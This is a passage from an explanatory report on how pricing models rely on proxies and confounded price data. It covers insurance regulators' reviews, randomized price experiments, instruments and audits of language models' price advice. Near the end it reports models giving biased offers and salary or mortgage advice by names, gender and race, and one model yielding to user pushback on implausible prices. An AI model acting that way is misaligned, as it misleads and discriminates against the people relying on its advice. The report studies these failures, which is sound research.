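Sales from another market can tell a driver from a proxy if the two features are related differently there. Suppose that in a second city the number of bathrooms varies as much as before but has nothing to do with size, and price is still 100 times true size. The developer takes both models there without retraining them. The two-feature model's error is

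100S − 40(S + e) − 40B = 60S − 40e − 40B

mean squared error = 3,600 + 800 + 2,400 = 6,800

and the size-only model's error is

100S − 66.7(S + e) = 33.3S − 66.7e

mean squared error = 1,111 + 2,222 = 3,333

The prices have a variance of 10,000, so the two-feature model explains 32% of it and the size-only model still explains 67%.

The shuffling test also gives 6,800, because shuffling breaks the link between bathrooms and size too. But a shuffled record keeps its old sale price, while prices in the second city come from buyers who saw the actual bathrooms. If bathrooms drove prices, prices there would vary with the number of bathrooms. The table compares the original example with the imagined one in which buyers pay for bathrooms.

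| Variance explained | Buyers pay nothing for bathrooms | Buyers pay for bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| First city, both features | 80% | 80% |
| First city, size only | 67% | 67% |
| Second city, both features | 32% | 71% |
| Second city, size only | 67% | 20% |

This test works only if the second city is quite different from the first. In the first city, the correlation between recorded size and bathrooms is 0.67. With everything else the same, the two-feature model stays ahead until that correlation falls below about 0.48. In the home sales from Denver, Jacksonville and Phoenix, the correlation between bathrooms and floor area was at least 0.7 in every city, so a developer who compared those three would probably see nothing wrong.

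*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Bigger homes have more bathrooms almost everywhere, so that correlation will appear in data from different cities. If a data broker used the wrong tax rate and created a false discount, the discount should disappear in data from another source. Comparing datasets is therefore likely to expose collection errors more often than it exposes natural proxies such as bathroom count.

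The survey also mentions a model of sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. A factory could test this by varying the speed and checking whether quality changed. The developer of a home valuation model can't add bathrooms to a random sample of homes, so they have to find a market where the correlation is weaker.

A more sensitive version of the test retrains the two-feature model in each city and compares the weights. In the second city, the weight on bathrooms would fall from 40 to 0, but the weight on recorded size would also change, from 40 to 67, although size drives the price in both cities. So an unstable weight is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself show that a feature is spurious. Weights can also change because buyers' tastes differ. A swimming pool that adds a lot to the price of a home in Phoenix may add little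 in a cold city.

Comparing several cities makes it less likely that one unusual market determines the result. The developer should also measure prices relative to each city's average, or differences in overall price levels will obscure other effects.

Testing a model on a different period or group of homes can also show that it relies on a feature that doesn't drive the price, if the feature and the price are no longer correlated there. For example, valuing homes before they are listed tests reliance on the list price, which doesn't exist yet.

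### Asking for a reason

When no suitable second market exists, a reviewer can at least ask why a feature should matter. American insurance regulators routinely ask this when they review insurers' models. These models predict the cost of claims rather than a sale price, but spurious features can get into them in the same ways.

In 2021, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators, adopted guidance on home and car insurance, which NAIC (2025) reprints in a draft manual. The guidance suggests that regulators obtain a rational explanation for each feature. The insurer should explain why an increase in the feature would raise or lower the predicted claims, and showing a correlation is not enough. Possible causes may be relevant, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no rational explanation,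 the regulator may examine the feature more closely.

That guidance covers generalized linear models, a family that includes least squares. It ranks the explanation at level 3 of 4, meaning that regulators need it only if earlier answers leave them with concerns. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), which covers random forests and boosted trees, moves the explanation to level 1, meaning that regulators need it to begin the review. Insurers should also supply at least one plot for every feature, showing how it relates to the outcome. In one of the appendix's examples, an insurer that uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage would have to justify the choice.

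Under the guidance, regulators can also ask whether the insurer tried small changes in one feature and how much the premium moved. They can check how the model performs on their own state's data and over time. The guidance warns that a winter storm in the third of five years can distort the model in both the testing and validation data, so comparing the two may not reveal the problem.

Regulators are also told to watch for features whose effect changes direction when the model accounts for other features. Suppose a feature on its own is associated with claims 1.5 times the average, and the full model reduces this to 1.25 times. That is a plausible correction for overlap with other features. But if the feature on its own is associated with claims 0.7 times the average and the full model raises this to 1.25 times, the regulator may want to know why.

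A reviewer can also ask the insurer for a list of the features it tried and rejected. If an insurer tests 1,000 features and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001, its evidence for that feature is much weaker than if it had tested only that one. Even if all 1,000 were unrelated to claims and independent of each other, at least one would have a p-value of 0.001 or lower about 63% of the time.

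### What a good reason can miss

The home-size model would probably pass this review if an insurance regulator applied it to home prices. Anyone can explain why more bathrooms should raise the price. The weight on bathrooms has the expected sign, and the sign doesn't reverse when recorded size is added as a feature, though the weight falls from 67 to 40. With enough sales, the p-value is tiny, and the weight is stable as long as size records stay equally inaccurate.

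This kind of review is best at catching features that look strange, such as crime data in a model of wind damage. It is much worse at catching a proxy that sounds sensible. It can also lead reviewers to reject a real driver because nobody has explained its effect yet.

People can also often find a reason for an effect in either direction. An older home might sell for more because of its character or for less because it needs repairs, so an explanation written after seeing the weights is weak evidence. A developer could make the check stricter by writing down the expected sign and rough size of each effect before training. In the New York apartment experiments, the model's weight of $350,000 per bathroom had the right sign, so only a check on size would have caught it.

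*The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, argued that a draft of the guidance would make regulators demand, without any basis in law, proof that a feature was causal or intuitive. The adopted text doesn't go that far. It says that it doesn't change any legal standard, and it lists the importance of causality versus correlation as a topic for possible future guidance.

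The insurers have a point when the model is used only to predict claims, since a reliable proxy can do that well. But NAIC also says that predictive models can give customers an incentive to prevent losses. That incentive works only for features that drive losses. A customer who earns a discount by changing a proxy pays less but is just as likely to make a claim.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often these reviews catch a spurious feature, because only regulators can see NAIC's reports. The draft manual would limit NAIC's reviews mostly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states. NAIC's staff don't recommend that a state accept or reject any particular feature, so the state's regulator has to decide whether an explanation is good enough.

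### Planting a spurious feature

A developer can test a detection method by planting a spurious feature in the data and checking whether the method finds it. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* did this in 2025 with California housing data. Its method estimates how strongly a neural network's output responds to each feature and how much that response varies from home to home, which the paper calls volatility. It tracks both during training.

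In the first of two tests, described earlier, the experimenters planted a feature that was useful only in the training data. The network's R² was 0.974 in training and −1.595 in validation, far worse than guessing the average value for every home. In the second test, they planted a leak, a slightly noisy copy of the home values, and the network's R² was 0.996 in both training and validation.

Volatility rose sharply and then fell in both tests, so the paper uses the validation score to tell the two problems apart. But that score alone showed that something had gone badly wrong in the first test, and a nearly perfect score would make most developers suspect a leak in the second. The experiment didn't include the hardest case, a spurious feature that predicts equally well in both sets without leaking the answer.

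The warning signs also appeared without planted features. The paper reports a similar spike in volatility on bike-rental data, which had none, and attributes it to overfitting. It classed the planted spurious feature as a "volatile specialist", meaning its effect depends heavily on context, but gave the same label to alcohol content and other well-known chemical markers in wine data. Bathrooms in the home-size example would look dependable by this standard, because they add $40,000 to every estimate and so have no volatility.

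Tests on invented formulas have a different gap, because they may not include the conditions that lead a model to rely on a proxy. Borgonovo and colleagues used a formula with ten features, two of them correlated, and true weights from 0 to 1.5. They report that their restricted methods were much better than ordinary shuffling at identifying the important features. This is good evidence that the methods can recover a formula's weights, but the model received accurate values of every driver, so it could predict the output without a proxy.

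A better test for pricing models would plant a false correlation in both the training data and the ordinary held-out data, and break it only in a final test set. It would also include models trained on data without the planted feature, to count false alarms, as the image experiments with hospital tags did.

A developer can also create a proxy problem without inventing a feature, by adding random errors to a driver that the records measure well. In the home-size example, raising the error variance in recorded size from 0.1 to 0.5 and retraining increases the weight on bathrooms from 15 to 40. Buyers' preferences haven't changed, so the extra 25 must come from the model using bathrooms as a proxy for size. A similarly large shift on real data would suggest that some of the feature's original weight also came from its use as a proxy.

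### Choosing a test

Changing one input takes little effort, so the developer can try it on every feature. The developer can then look for a second market only when a feature moves the estimate a lot and someone, such as an owner planning a renovation, might act on it.

| Test | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one input | The model and some typical items | How far the estimate moves | Whether the price would move too |
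| Shuffle the feature | The model and held-out records | How much accuracy depends on the feature | Whether the feature is a driver; can be misleading if shuffling creates impossible items |
| Shuffle among similar items | The same, plus a way to predict the feature from the others | How much accuracy depends on what only this feature supplies | Reliance on information it shares with other features |
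| Retrain without the feature | The training data and the means to retrain | What dropping the feature would cost in accuracy | Reliance of the model already in use, when other features can fill in |
| Compare another market or period | Sales where the feature and the suspected driver are related differently | Whether prices follow the feature once the usual correlation is gone | Proxies whose correlation is the same everywhere; can mistake a change in tastes for a spurious feature |
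| Check the expected direction and size | An expectation from before training | Effects that are backwards or far too large | Spurious effects that look normal |
| Ask for a reason | Someone who knows the market | Features with no sensible link to the price | Proxies that sound sensible |
| Plant a spurious feature | The means to retrain and a known false correlation | Whether a detection method finds that kind of error, and how often it gives false alarms | Errors unlike the planted one |

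## How can a seller check that the model has the effect of price right?

A seller can change its own prices, so the best check on a demand model is an experiment that sets them at random. The developer of a home valuation model can't run the equivalent experiment, which would mean adding bathrooms to a random sample of homes. A seller that can't experiment with its prices has to search its records for price changes that had nothing to do with demand.

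### Letting a coin decide the price

The hotel in the earlier example usually charges $150. Its true elasticity is −3, but its model learned −2 because the hotel charged more on busy nights. To check the model, the hotel could toss a coin for each night and charge $165 for heads and $135 for tails, which is 10% above or below its usual price. Busy nights would then get each price about equally often. The elasticity can be read from the ratio of average sales at the low price to average sales at the high one:

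(165/135)³ = 1.83 if the elasticity is −3

(165/135)² = 1.49 if the elasticity is −2

The experiment costs money because neither price is the best. If the true elasticity were −3, the hotel would earn an average of $4,842 a night instead of $5,000. The experiment also takes time because demand varies by about 20% from night to night. The table shows roughly how many nights the hotel needs to estimate the elasticity to within 0.5 with 95% confidence.

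| Price change, up or down | Nights needed | Profit lost per night | Total profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,100 | $1.50 | $9,200 |
| 5% | 245 | $38 | $9,300 |
| 10% | 61 | $158 | $9,600 |
| 20% | 15 | $732 | $11,000 |

Smaller price changes cost the hotel less per night, but the experiment then needs so many more nights that the total cost hardly changes. At 1%, it would take almost 17 years. The 10% version takes two months and costs less than two weeks at the $200 the model recommends, which would lose the hotel $781 a night.

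Customers may also object. A guest who paid $165 could resent hearing that someone else paid $135, and could stay resentful after the experiment ends. If the seller varies the price by night instead of by guest, everyone at least sees the same price for the same date.

### Buyers who move between prices

Setting prices by coin toss removes the link between price and demand, but guests can still react to the experiment itself. At an elasticity of −3, the hotel sells about 75 rooms on expensive nights and 137 on cheap ones. Suppose 10 guests with flexible dates move from each expensive night to a cheap one nearby. Sales become 65 and 147, which implies an elasticity of about −4.1 and a best price of $133. But if the hotel charged $133 every night, it wouldn't gain those extra guests, because there would be no expensive nights for them to move from.

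*Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) studies a related problem, in which buyers put off a purchase until the price drops. It proposes an experiment with three prices instead of two, which removes the resulting bias if the gaps between prices are small and the experiment is long. However, the estimates can be noisier than those from a simple comparison of same-day sales.

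The same thing happens between products. If a shop raises the price of some products, some buyers switch to products whose prices stayed the same, so sales of the first group fall further than they would if every price rose. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) shows that this can reverse the sign of the estimated effect on profit. For example, if the hotel were charging $140, it should raise its price to $150, but it would cut the price if it relied on an elasticity of −4.1. Randomizing by customer avoids the problem when there is plenty of stock, but the bias returns when stock is limited, because customers offered different prices compete for the same items.

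*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) compared two ways of testing a higher guest fee on Airbnb. One assigned the fee to individual listings, and the other assigned it to whole clusters of listings, so that guests had fewer chances to switch between listings with and without the higher fee. Interference between listings accounted for at least 32.6% of the effect estimated from individual listings. A second experiment of similar size found a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

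### Random prices at a grocery chain

The largest direct comparison of random and ordinary price changes comes from a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, estimated an average elasticity of −0.34 from random prices at 82 stores and −1.97 from ordinary price changes at 34 other stores. A 10% price rise would cut sales by about 3% under the first estimate and 17% under the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the experiment included 389,890 random prices for 409 products over 35 weeks.

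The gap also appeared in individual categories and products, and it was wider when the researchers allowed for existing differences between the two groups of stores. It remained when they controlled for promotions, looked only at changes in the base price, or allowed for longer-term effects.

The gap is in the direction the hotel formula predicts for a shop that discounts when demand is strong. But the experimental figure is hard to believe as a guide to permanent prices. At an elasticity of −0.34, the chain could raise any price and earn more, and the formula would set no limit. Roemheld, one of two evaluators of the paper's 2026 version, objected that the estimates imply far more profit than grocers are known to make. The other, who was anonymous, thought part of the gap might come from assuming one constant elasticity when the response changes with the price.

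One possible explanation is that shoppers barely notice a random change on one shelf but would go elsewhere if the whole store became expensive. In that case, both the experiment and its critics could be right. An experiment measures only the response to the price changes tested, so a seller that wants to set a lasting price should test lasting changes.

Stores sometimes change prices in a way that happens to resemble an experiment. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) found 38 usable periods when a store in the Dominick's chain moved most of its prices at least 3% away from those of other stores in its pricing zone. In 63% of them, sales in the category moved in the opposite direction to price over the first eight weeks. But the same calculation also produced sizeable "effects" where it should have found none. Those false effects had a standard deviation of 0.12,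 while the usual formula put the typical margin of error at 0.02. With that much noise, the data can't distinguish a good model from one that predicts a response to price several times too large.

### Instruments and the price of an airline ticket

A seller can use an instrument to find useful price changes in old records. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an airline. A big conference that the analyst doesn't know about pushes up both fares and bookings, as a trade fair does for the hotel. A higher fuel price also pushes up fares, but it affects bookings only through the fare. The airline can therefore compare bookings when fuel is expensive with bookings when it is cheap.

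Suppose a rise in fuel costs goes with 2% higher fares and 6% fewer bookings. The estimated elasticity is −6/2 = −3. In the notation of the hotel example, with z as the instrument,

estimated elasticity = cov(z, log q)/cov(z, log p) = β + cov(z, ξ)/cov(z, log p)

The estimate is right if the last term is zero. That requires the instrument to be unrelated to hidden demand and to affect sales only through the price. The instrument must also move the price, because otherwise the method would divide by zero.

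An analyst can check whether fuel costs move fares, but usually has to assume that fuel costs are unrelated to demand for flights except through fares. That assumption could fail because oil is often expensive when the economy is booming and companies are sending more people on business trips. Expensive petrol might also persuade some drivers to fly.

Small violations matter most when the instrument is weak. Suppose a rise in fuel costs coincides with a 0.2% increase in demand. If the fuel costs raise fares by 2%, bookings fall by 5.8% instead of 6%, and the estimate is −2.9. If they raise fares by only 0.2%, bookings fall by 0.4% instead of 0.6%, and the estimate is −2.

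The usual procedure, two-stage least squares, first predicts the price from the instrument and the other features, then relates sales to the predicted price. It assumes straight-line relationships and the same response from every customer. Hartford and colleagues replaced both stages with neural networks, a method they call Deep IV. The first network estimates how likely each fare is at a given fuel cost. The second predicts sales at each fare, and is trained so that the average of its predictions over the likely fares matches actual sales.

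The Deep IV paper tested its method on simulated sales to seven groups of customers, whose sensitivity to price varied over the day. The test used a fixed grid of prices, so a high price no longer signalled high demand. Deep IV did best throughout, and an ordinary neural network did far worse than two-stage least squares, even when confounding was weak. Two-stage least squares was limited by its simple assumptions and didn't improve with more data.

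This simulation became a standard benchmark. In *BGM-IV*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on an airline-ticket version with three sample sizes and five strengths of confounding. It had the lowest error in all 15 combinations. With 1,000 records, its error was 58–63% lower than the best of five rivals. They also tried using the fares actually charged to train the part that predicts sales, without using the instrument to correct for confounding. In a version with amplified confounding, this raised the error by 18% at the weakest setting they tried and multiplied it by 3.6 at the strongest.

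The benchmark comes with a valid instrument, so these results don't show whether a real seller could find one. In the grocery study, Bray and colleagues tried four plausible instruments, including the wholesale price and the price of raw inputs, and none produced an estimate that matched the experiment's. Either the instruments were invalid or shoppers respond differently to ordinary price changes than to experimental ones.

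### Two ways to give a model an instrument

A developer who has a valid instrument might simply add it to the model's features. This is a mistake, and the hotel shows why. Suppose that the price changes unrelated to demand all come from a recorded cost, z, so that

log p = 0.5ξ + z

Given both the price and the cost, a model can work out hidden demand exactly, since ξ = 2(log p − z). Leaving aside random variation in sales, it then learns

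log q = −3 log p + 2(log p − z) = −log p − 2z

With the cost included, the model reproduces every sale in the records, but its elasticity is −1, even further from the truth than the −2 it learned without the cost. When the software raises the price and leaves the cost unchanged, the model treats the higher price as a sign of a busy night.

The control-function method supplies the same information in a different form. The developer first predicts the price from the cost and gives the model the residual, r, which is the part of the price that the cost doesn't explain. Here r = 0.5ξ, so the model learns

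log q = −3 log p + 2r

and the elasticity is right. The two equations make identical predictions for past nights. They differ in what the software holds fixed when it tries a new price. Holding the residual fixed keeps demand the same, which is what the seller wants to know about.

Control functions need a valid instrument, just as two-stage least squares does. They also need a given residual to indicate the same level of demand throughout the records. It won't if the hotel reacts to demand more strongly in summer than in winter, and a model that doesn't allow for this will still get the price effect wrong.

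Hong and colleagues compared the two forms in their third experiment, using the simulated tissue sales on which they had measured counterfactual error. The simulator provides two valid instruments. One is the product's cost to the chain when the chain last set the regular price, and the other is a number drawn at the start of each promotion that affects the size of the discount. The table gives the results with confounding.

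| Model | Forecast error: none | Forecast error: residuals | Forecast error: raw | Counterfactual error: none | Counterfactual error: residuals | Counterfactual error: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.306 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.153 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.354 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.179 |
| TabPFN | 0.353 | 0.325 | 0.329 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.193 |
| TabFM | 0.411 | 0.365 | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.123 |
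| CCPFN | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.407 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.358 | 0.344 | 0.393 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.088 |

Using residuals reduced the counterfactual error of five of the six models, although only the first three improved by much. Using raw instruments increased the error of all six. With raw instruments, LightGBM, TabICLv2 and TabPFN had larger errors than a model that predicts no response to price, whose error would be 0.144.

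Raw instruments also improved the forecasts of every model except Chronos-2, so a developer who compared held-out accuracy with and without them would usually keep them. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that choosing by forecast error would select the raw instruments is a little too strong, because a developer who tried all three forms would have picked the residuals for four of the six models, and for TabFM the difference was tiny. But the developer would have to know to try residuals, and would still have picked the wrong form for TabICLv2 by relying on forecast accuracy.

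### Relating what is left over

Double ML, the econometric method in the earlier comparisons, starts by predicting both the price and the sales from the other features. Suppose that the season, weekday and local events lead one model to expect a price of $160 and another to expect 90 bookings. The hotel actually charged $168 and took 78. The price was 5% higher than predicted and bookings were 13% lower. Double ML collects these differences for every night and fits a line through them:

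estimated elasticity = Σ r_p r_q / Σ r_p²

where r_p and r_q are the differences in price and sales on the logarithmic scale. To keep a flexible model from memorizing a night's results, the method makes each prediction with a model trained on other nights. The Zalando forecaster that coped better with unfamiliar discounts used a similar idea.

In this basic form, the method assumes that the features include everything that influenced both price and demand. If the hotel's records leave out trade fairs, both price and bookings are higher than predicted during a fair, and the hotel's estimate stays at −2 no matter how good the two prediction models are. The method also needs some price variation that the features can't predict. If a shopkeeper always prices umbrellas by the weather, the weather predicts the price so well that almost no variation is left for estimating the effect of price.

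Hong and colleagues avoided the first problem by adding instruments and applying two-stage least squares to the differences. Their version's counterfactual error was 0.046 with confounding and 0.048 without, close to the minimum of 0.042 that rounding allows. But it benefited from treating regular prices and discounts as separate inputs, because the simulator's shoppers respond to the two separately. A retailer wouldn't know in advance whether its own shoppers behave that way.

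### Testing a recommended price on loan records

A seller may care less about the elasticity than about whether the recommended price is costing it money. Bertsimas and Kallus designed a test for this. It works like this for a lender that wants to check an interest rate:

1. Estimate how many applicants would accept each possible rate. For each applicant, look at similar people who were offered about that rate, then average the results over all applicants.
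2. Use this curve to find the most profitable rate, and calculate how much more it earns than the recommended one.
3. Redraw the records at random many times and repeat the estimate, to see how large a difference could arise by chance.
4. Reject the recommended rate if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Averaging over all applicants is the important step, because it estimates what the same mix of people would do at either rate. A simple regression compares the people who were offered 5% with the people who were offered 8%, and the 8% group probably had worse credit.

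Bertsimas and Kallus first tried the test on simulated sales. The best price was 2.50, but an ordinary predictive model with enough data would choose 4.33, at which the seller made no profit. With fewer than a few hundred records, the test rejected the true best price too often.

They then applied the test to an American data set of online car loans, which they divided into 16 segments by credit score, loan length and season. The table shows the number of segments in which the test rejected the rates at the 5% level.

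| Method of choosing the rate | Segments rejected, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Flexible regression of profit on the rate | 13 |
| Logistic regression on the rate | 9 |
| Logistic regression with an adjustment for confounding | 2 |

The adjustment predicts the rate each applicant would normally get from the credit score, loan amount and other features. It then calculates how typical the actual offer was and adds that measure to the model of acceptance. Averaged over the segments, the adjusted method recovered 70% of the profit lost by the flexible regression and 36% of the profit lost by the simple logistic regression (the 36–70% mentioned earlier). In three segments, however, the simple logistic regression had a smaller estimated loss than the adjusted method.

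These results are good evidence that confounding can cost a lender money, but they depend on the same assumption as basic double ML. Bertsimas and Kallus argue that the recorded features cover everything about the customer that could have affected the rate, but the description of the data set says only that rates depended on "credit information and other criteria". If one of those criteria is missing from the records, the test compares the recommended rate with the wrong curve. A rate that passes may still be a poor one, because a small segment may have too few loans to reveal a loss.

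### Learning from many stores, or from a platform's own fees

A chain also has data from many stores that sell the same product. Each store may have charged only two or three prices, too few to estimate its price response reliably, so it makes sense to combine the stores' data. But stores in rich areas tend to charge more and still sell more, so a model fitted to all the stores at once can wrongly predict that raising prices will increase sales.

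*Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026) proposes a way around this. Its model receives every price a store charged, since those prices carry information about the store's unobserved demand, but the sales at two of the prices are withheld. The model predicts a demand line for the store, and training scores that line on the withheld sales at one of the two prices, chosen at random. If the model's input revealed which price would be scored, the model could predict the sales there correctly with a line of any slope.

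The method requires each store to have charged two different prices, at times unrelated to short-term swings in sales. A manager who cuts the price after a slow week because they expect another would violate this requirement. A seller can't tell from the records alone whether the requirement is met.

In simulations with strong confounding and two prices per store, the method's squared error for the level of demand was 0.65, close to the minimum possible of 0.60. The error was 2.00 for a standard method for learning across stores and 25.8 for a single regression on all the stores. When confounding was weak, the standard method had the lower error, 0.43 compared with 0.95, because hiding sales discards useful data.

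Gupta and Kamble also tried it on records from a British online gift retailer, treating each product like a store. It forecast sales in a later period better than both alternatives. But only 39% of its demand lines sloped downwards in the median run, and the share ranged from 0% to 100% across runs. They therefore treat the result as evidence about forecasting and do not claim to have found the effect of price.

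Platforms such as ticket resellers and food-delivery services may be able to use their own fees as an instrument. Ai and colleagues point out that a platform sets its fee before it sees that period's demand. If the model's features include everything the platform knew about demand at the time, the fee is unrelated to whatever else, besides price, affects demand, even if the platform chose the fee by studying past sales. The argument fails if an employee raises the fee because of a concert that isn't in the data.

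Sellers' costs and offers on these platforms also need to vary enough to reveal the demand curve. In a stable market they don't, and Ai and colleagues show that the platform then has to make small random changes to its fee. These changes can shrink over time, to a tenth of their original size after 10,000 periods. The total revenue lost to learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so a platform that runs 100 times as long loses about 10 times as much.

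## Do language models that give price advice rely on irrelevant details?

People now ask general language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, what to offer for a used car or what to charge for a product. A trained pricing model uses a fixed list of features, so one trained on floor area and bathrooms can't respond to the seller's name. A language model takes in the whole request, so any detail can change the price it suggests, including a name, the background of a photo or a number the user happens to mention.

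This flexibility can be useful. *LLP* (2025) describes a language-model system that suggests prices for second-hand goods from the seller's photos and description, which can show wear and tear that a standard field would miss. But it also makes the model harder to check. A developer can test a model that has a fixed set of features by changing each one in turn, but a written request can include any number of details, so a tester has to guess which ones matter.

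### The seller's name

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) tested whether a person's name changes a model's advice. They wrote 42 requests and varied the name in each, using 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women. They repeated every combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers. The main model was a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

In nine of the requests, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from the named person and asked what initial offer to make. Some requests gave no details about the item, some described it, and some added an outside estimate of its value. The table shows the average offers.

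| Item and information given | Black men's names | White men's names | Black women's names | White women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $86 | $226 | $61 | $81 |
| Bicycle, described | $340 | $351 | $336 | $332 |
| Bicycle, with $500 estimate | $394 | $396 | $393 | $394 |
| Car, no details | $16,375 | $19,165 | $16,444 | $18,270 |
| Car, described | $8,149 | $8,408 | $8,202 | $7,990 |
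| Car, with $15,000 estimate | $12,258 | $12,475 | $12,372 | $12,447 |
| House, no details | $383,590 | $360,700 | $319,690 | $336,275 |
| House, described | $270,735 | $296,336 | $280,685 | $308,720 |
| House, with $500,000 estimate | $449,375 | $449,750 | $449,450 | $449,600 |

The seller's name doesn't affect a bicycle's value, but a model can use it as a proxy when the request doesn't say what kind of bicycle it is. Salinas and colleagues designed the purchase requests to bring out stereotypes about wealth, and the offers fit that explanation. When the request gave the make, model and year, the average gap in offers between white and Black names fell from $80 to $4 for the bicycle and from about $2,300 to $24 for the car. The $24 gap is small because it averages two larger, opposite gaps. White men's names got $259 more than Black men's, while white women's names got $212 less than Black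 women's.

Describing the house made the racial gap larger. Without a description, sellers with Black names got slightly higher offers on average, but with one, sellers with white names got about $27,000 more. The description gave the size, age and city but not the neighborhood. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

Adding an estimate of the item's value removed most of the differences. The paper calls the resulting offers virtually identical, but offers for the car were still $146, or about 1%, higher for white names, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Five other models produced broadly similar results. Every Black name had the surname Washington and every white name had the surname Becker, so the audit can't separate the effect of the first name from that of the surname.

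### Relying on a number instead

When the request included an estimate, the suggested offers were about 79% of the estimate for the bicycle, 83% for the car and 90% for the house, almost regardless of the seller's name. Good advice then depends on an accurate estimate. The house request used a Zillow price, and a buyer who supplied one that was too high would presumably be told to offer too much.

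*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) examines reliance on irrelevant details in 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model received a detailed product brief and a suggested price from an intern, a manager or a consulting firm. Both models shifted their recommendations toward the suggested price, much as people anchor on a number they have been given, but they gave less weight to implausible prices.

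Claude often stopped rejecting a suggested price when the user questioned its answer and repeated the suggestion. The product cost $12 to make, and the researchers tested suggestions from $10 to $160. After repeated pushback, Claude still rejected $10 in 87% of the conversations that remained unresolved, but rejected $160 in only 19%. GPT-5.4 Mini continued to reject most suggestions that made no economic sense.

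### Why one user can't see the pattern

A buyer who asks a language model what to offer a seller gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Asking again with a different name for the seller would reveal little about whether the name affected the answer, because the model can give different answers to the same request.

In the car offers with an estimate, the average gap between white and Black names was $146, but the paper's margins of error imply that individual offers typically varied by $500–$600. This makes the gap hard to see in a single comparison. If the offers follow a bell curve, a white name would get the higher offer only about 57% of the time. With 2,000 answers for each group, the margin of error on the gap shrinks to about $34, and the pattern becomes clear.

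A tester can find such gaps by writing one request, making versions that differ in a single detail, and sending each version many times in separate conversations. Using several names for each group and several wordings of the request makes it less likely that one unusual name or phrase explains the result.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used this approach to study salary estimates. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated salaries, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, although the difference could go either way on any one résumé. The versions also described men and women in different words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which accounted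 for part of the gap.

### Tests of newer models

The Stanford results come from GPT-4-era models, and no audit of 2025 or 2026 models seems to have repeated the test of sellers' names. But *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether another irrelevant detail changes a product's estimated price. Lee bought a necklace online for $2.43, photographed it in four settings and asked models to estimate its price. Each estimate in the table is the geometric mean of seven to ten answers.

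| Model | Necklace alone | Worn with formal clothes | Worn at a party | Worn in a recycling yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $19 | $62 | $29 | $19 |
| GPT-5.6 | $31 | $61 | $129 | $46 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33 | $62 | $45 | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | $46 | $104 | $50 | $29 |

All four models priced the necklace higher with formal clothes than on its own, but their results had little else in common. The setting is probably a reasonable proxy for price, since people in tailored blazers may well wear more expensive jewelry on average. It misleads here because the necklace was the same in every setting.

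Lee used only one necklace, and because the photographs also differed in lighting and pose, the results don't show which detail mattered. When Lee described the scenes in words instead, all six models tested still priced the necklace 2.2 to 3.9 times higher in the formal setting than in the yard. An instruction to ignore clothing and setting reduced this ratio for Claude Fable 5's photo estimates from 3.3 to 2.6 and had no detectable effect on the other models.

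Most of the recent audits that vary names or identity are about pay or loans. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), Born, Curhan and Bowles sent four models 80,000 requests for salary negotiation advice. The men's and women's requests differed only in names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher target for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that several generations of models recommended higher mortgage rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Simple changes to the prompt reduced the gap.

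Other studies disagree about gender. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models recommended higher salaries for women. *When AI Sets Wages* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) found no gender gap when eight models set hourly rates for freelancers. The freelancers' profiles contained plenty of other information, so their names may have had less effect. But Keita and colleagues found a gap even with detailed résumés.

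When Cohen and colleagues changed the location on freelancers' listings from the Philippines to the United States, the average rate GPT-4o suggested rose 107%, from $19.07 to $39.40. Asking the model not to use location cut the gap to 54%, and a more forceful instruction cut it to 25%. Location is relevant to predicting what a freelancer charges now, but a client who wants to know what the work is worth may not want it to count.

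Some tests find no significant effect from irrelevant details. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases, and that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them could affect the results about as much as changing the names did.

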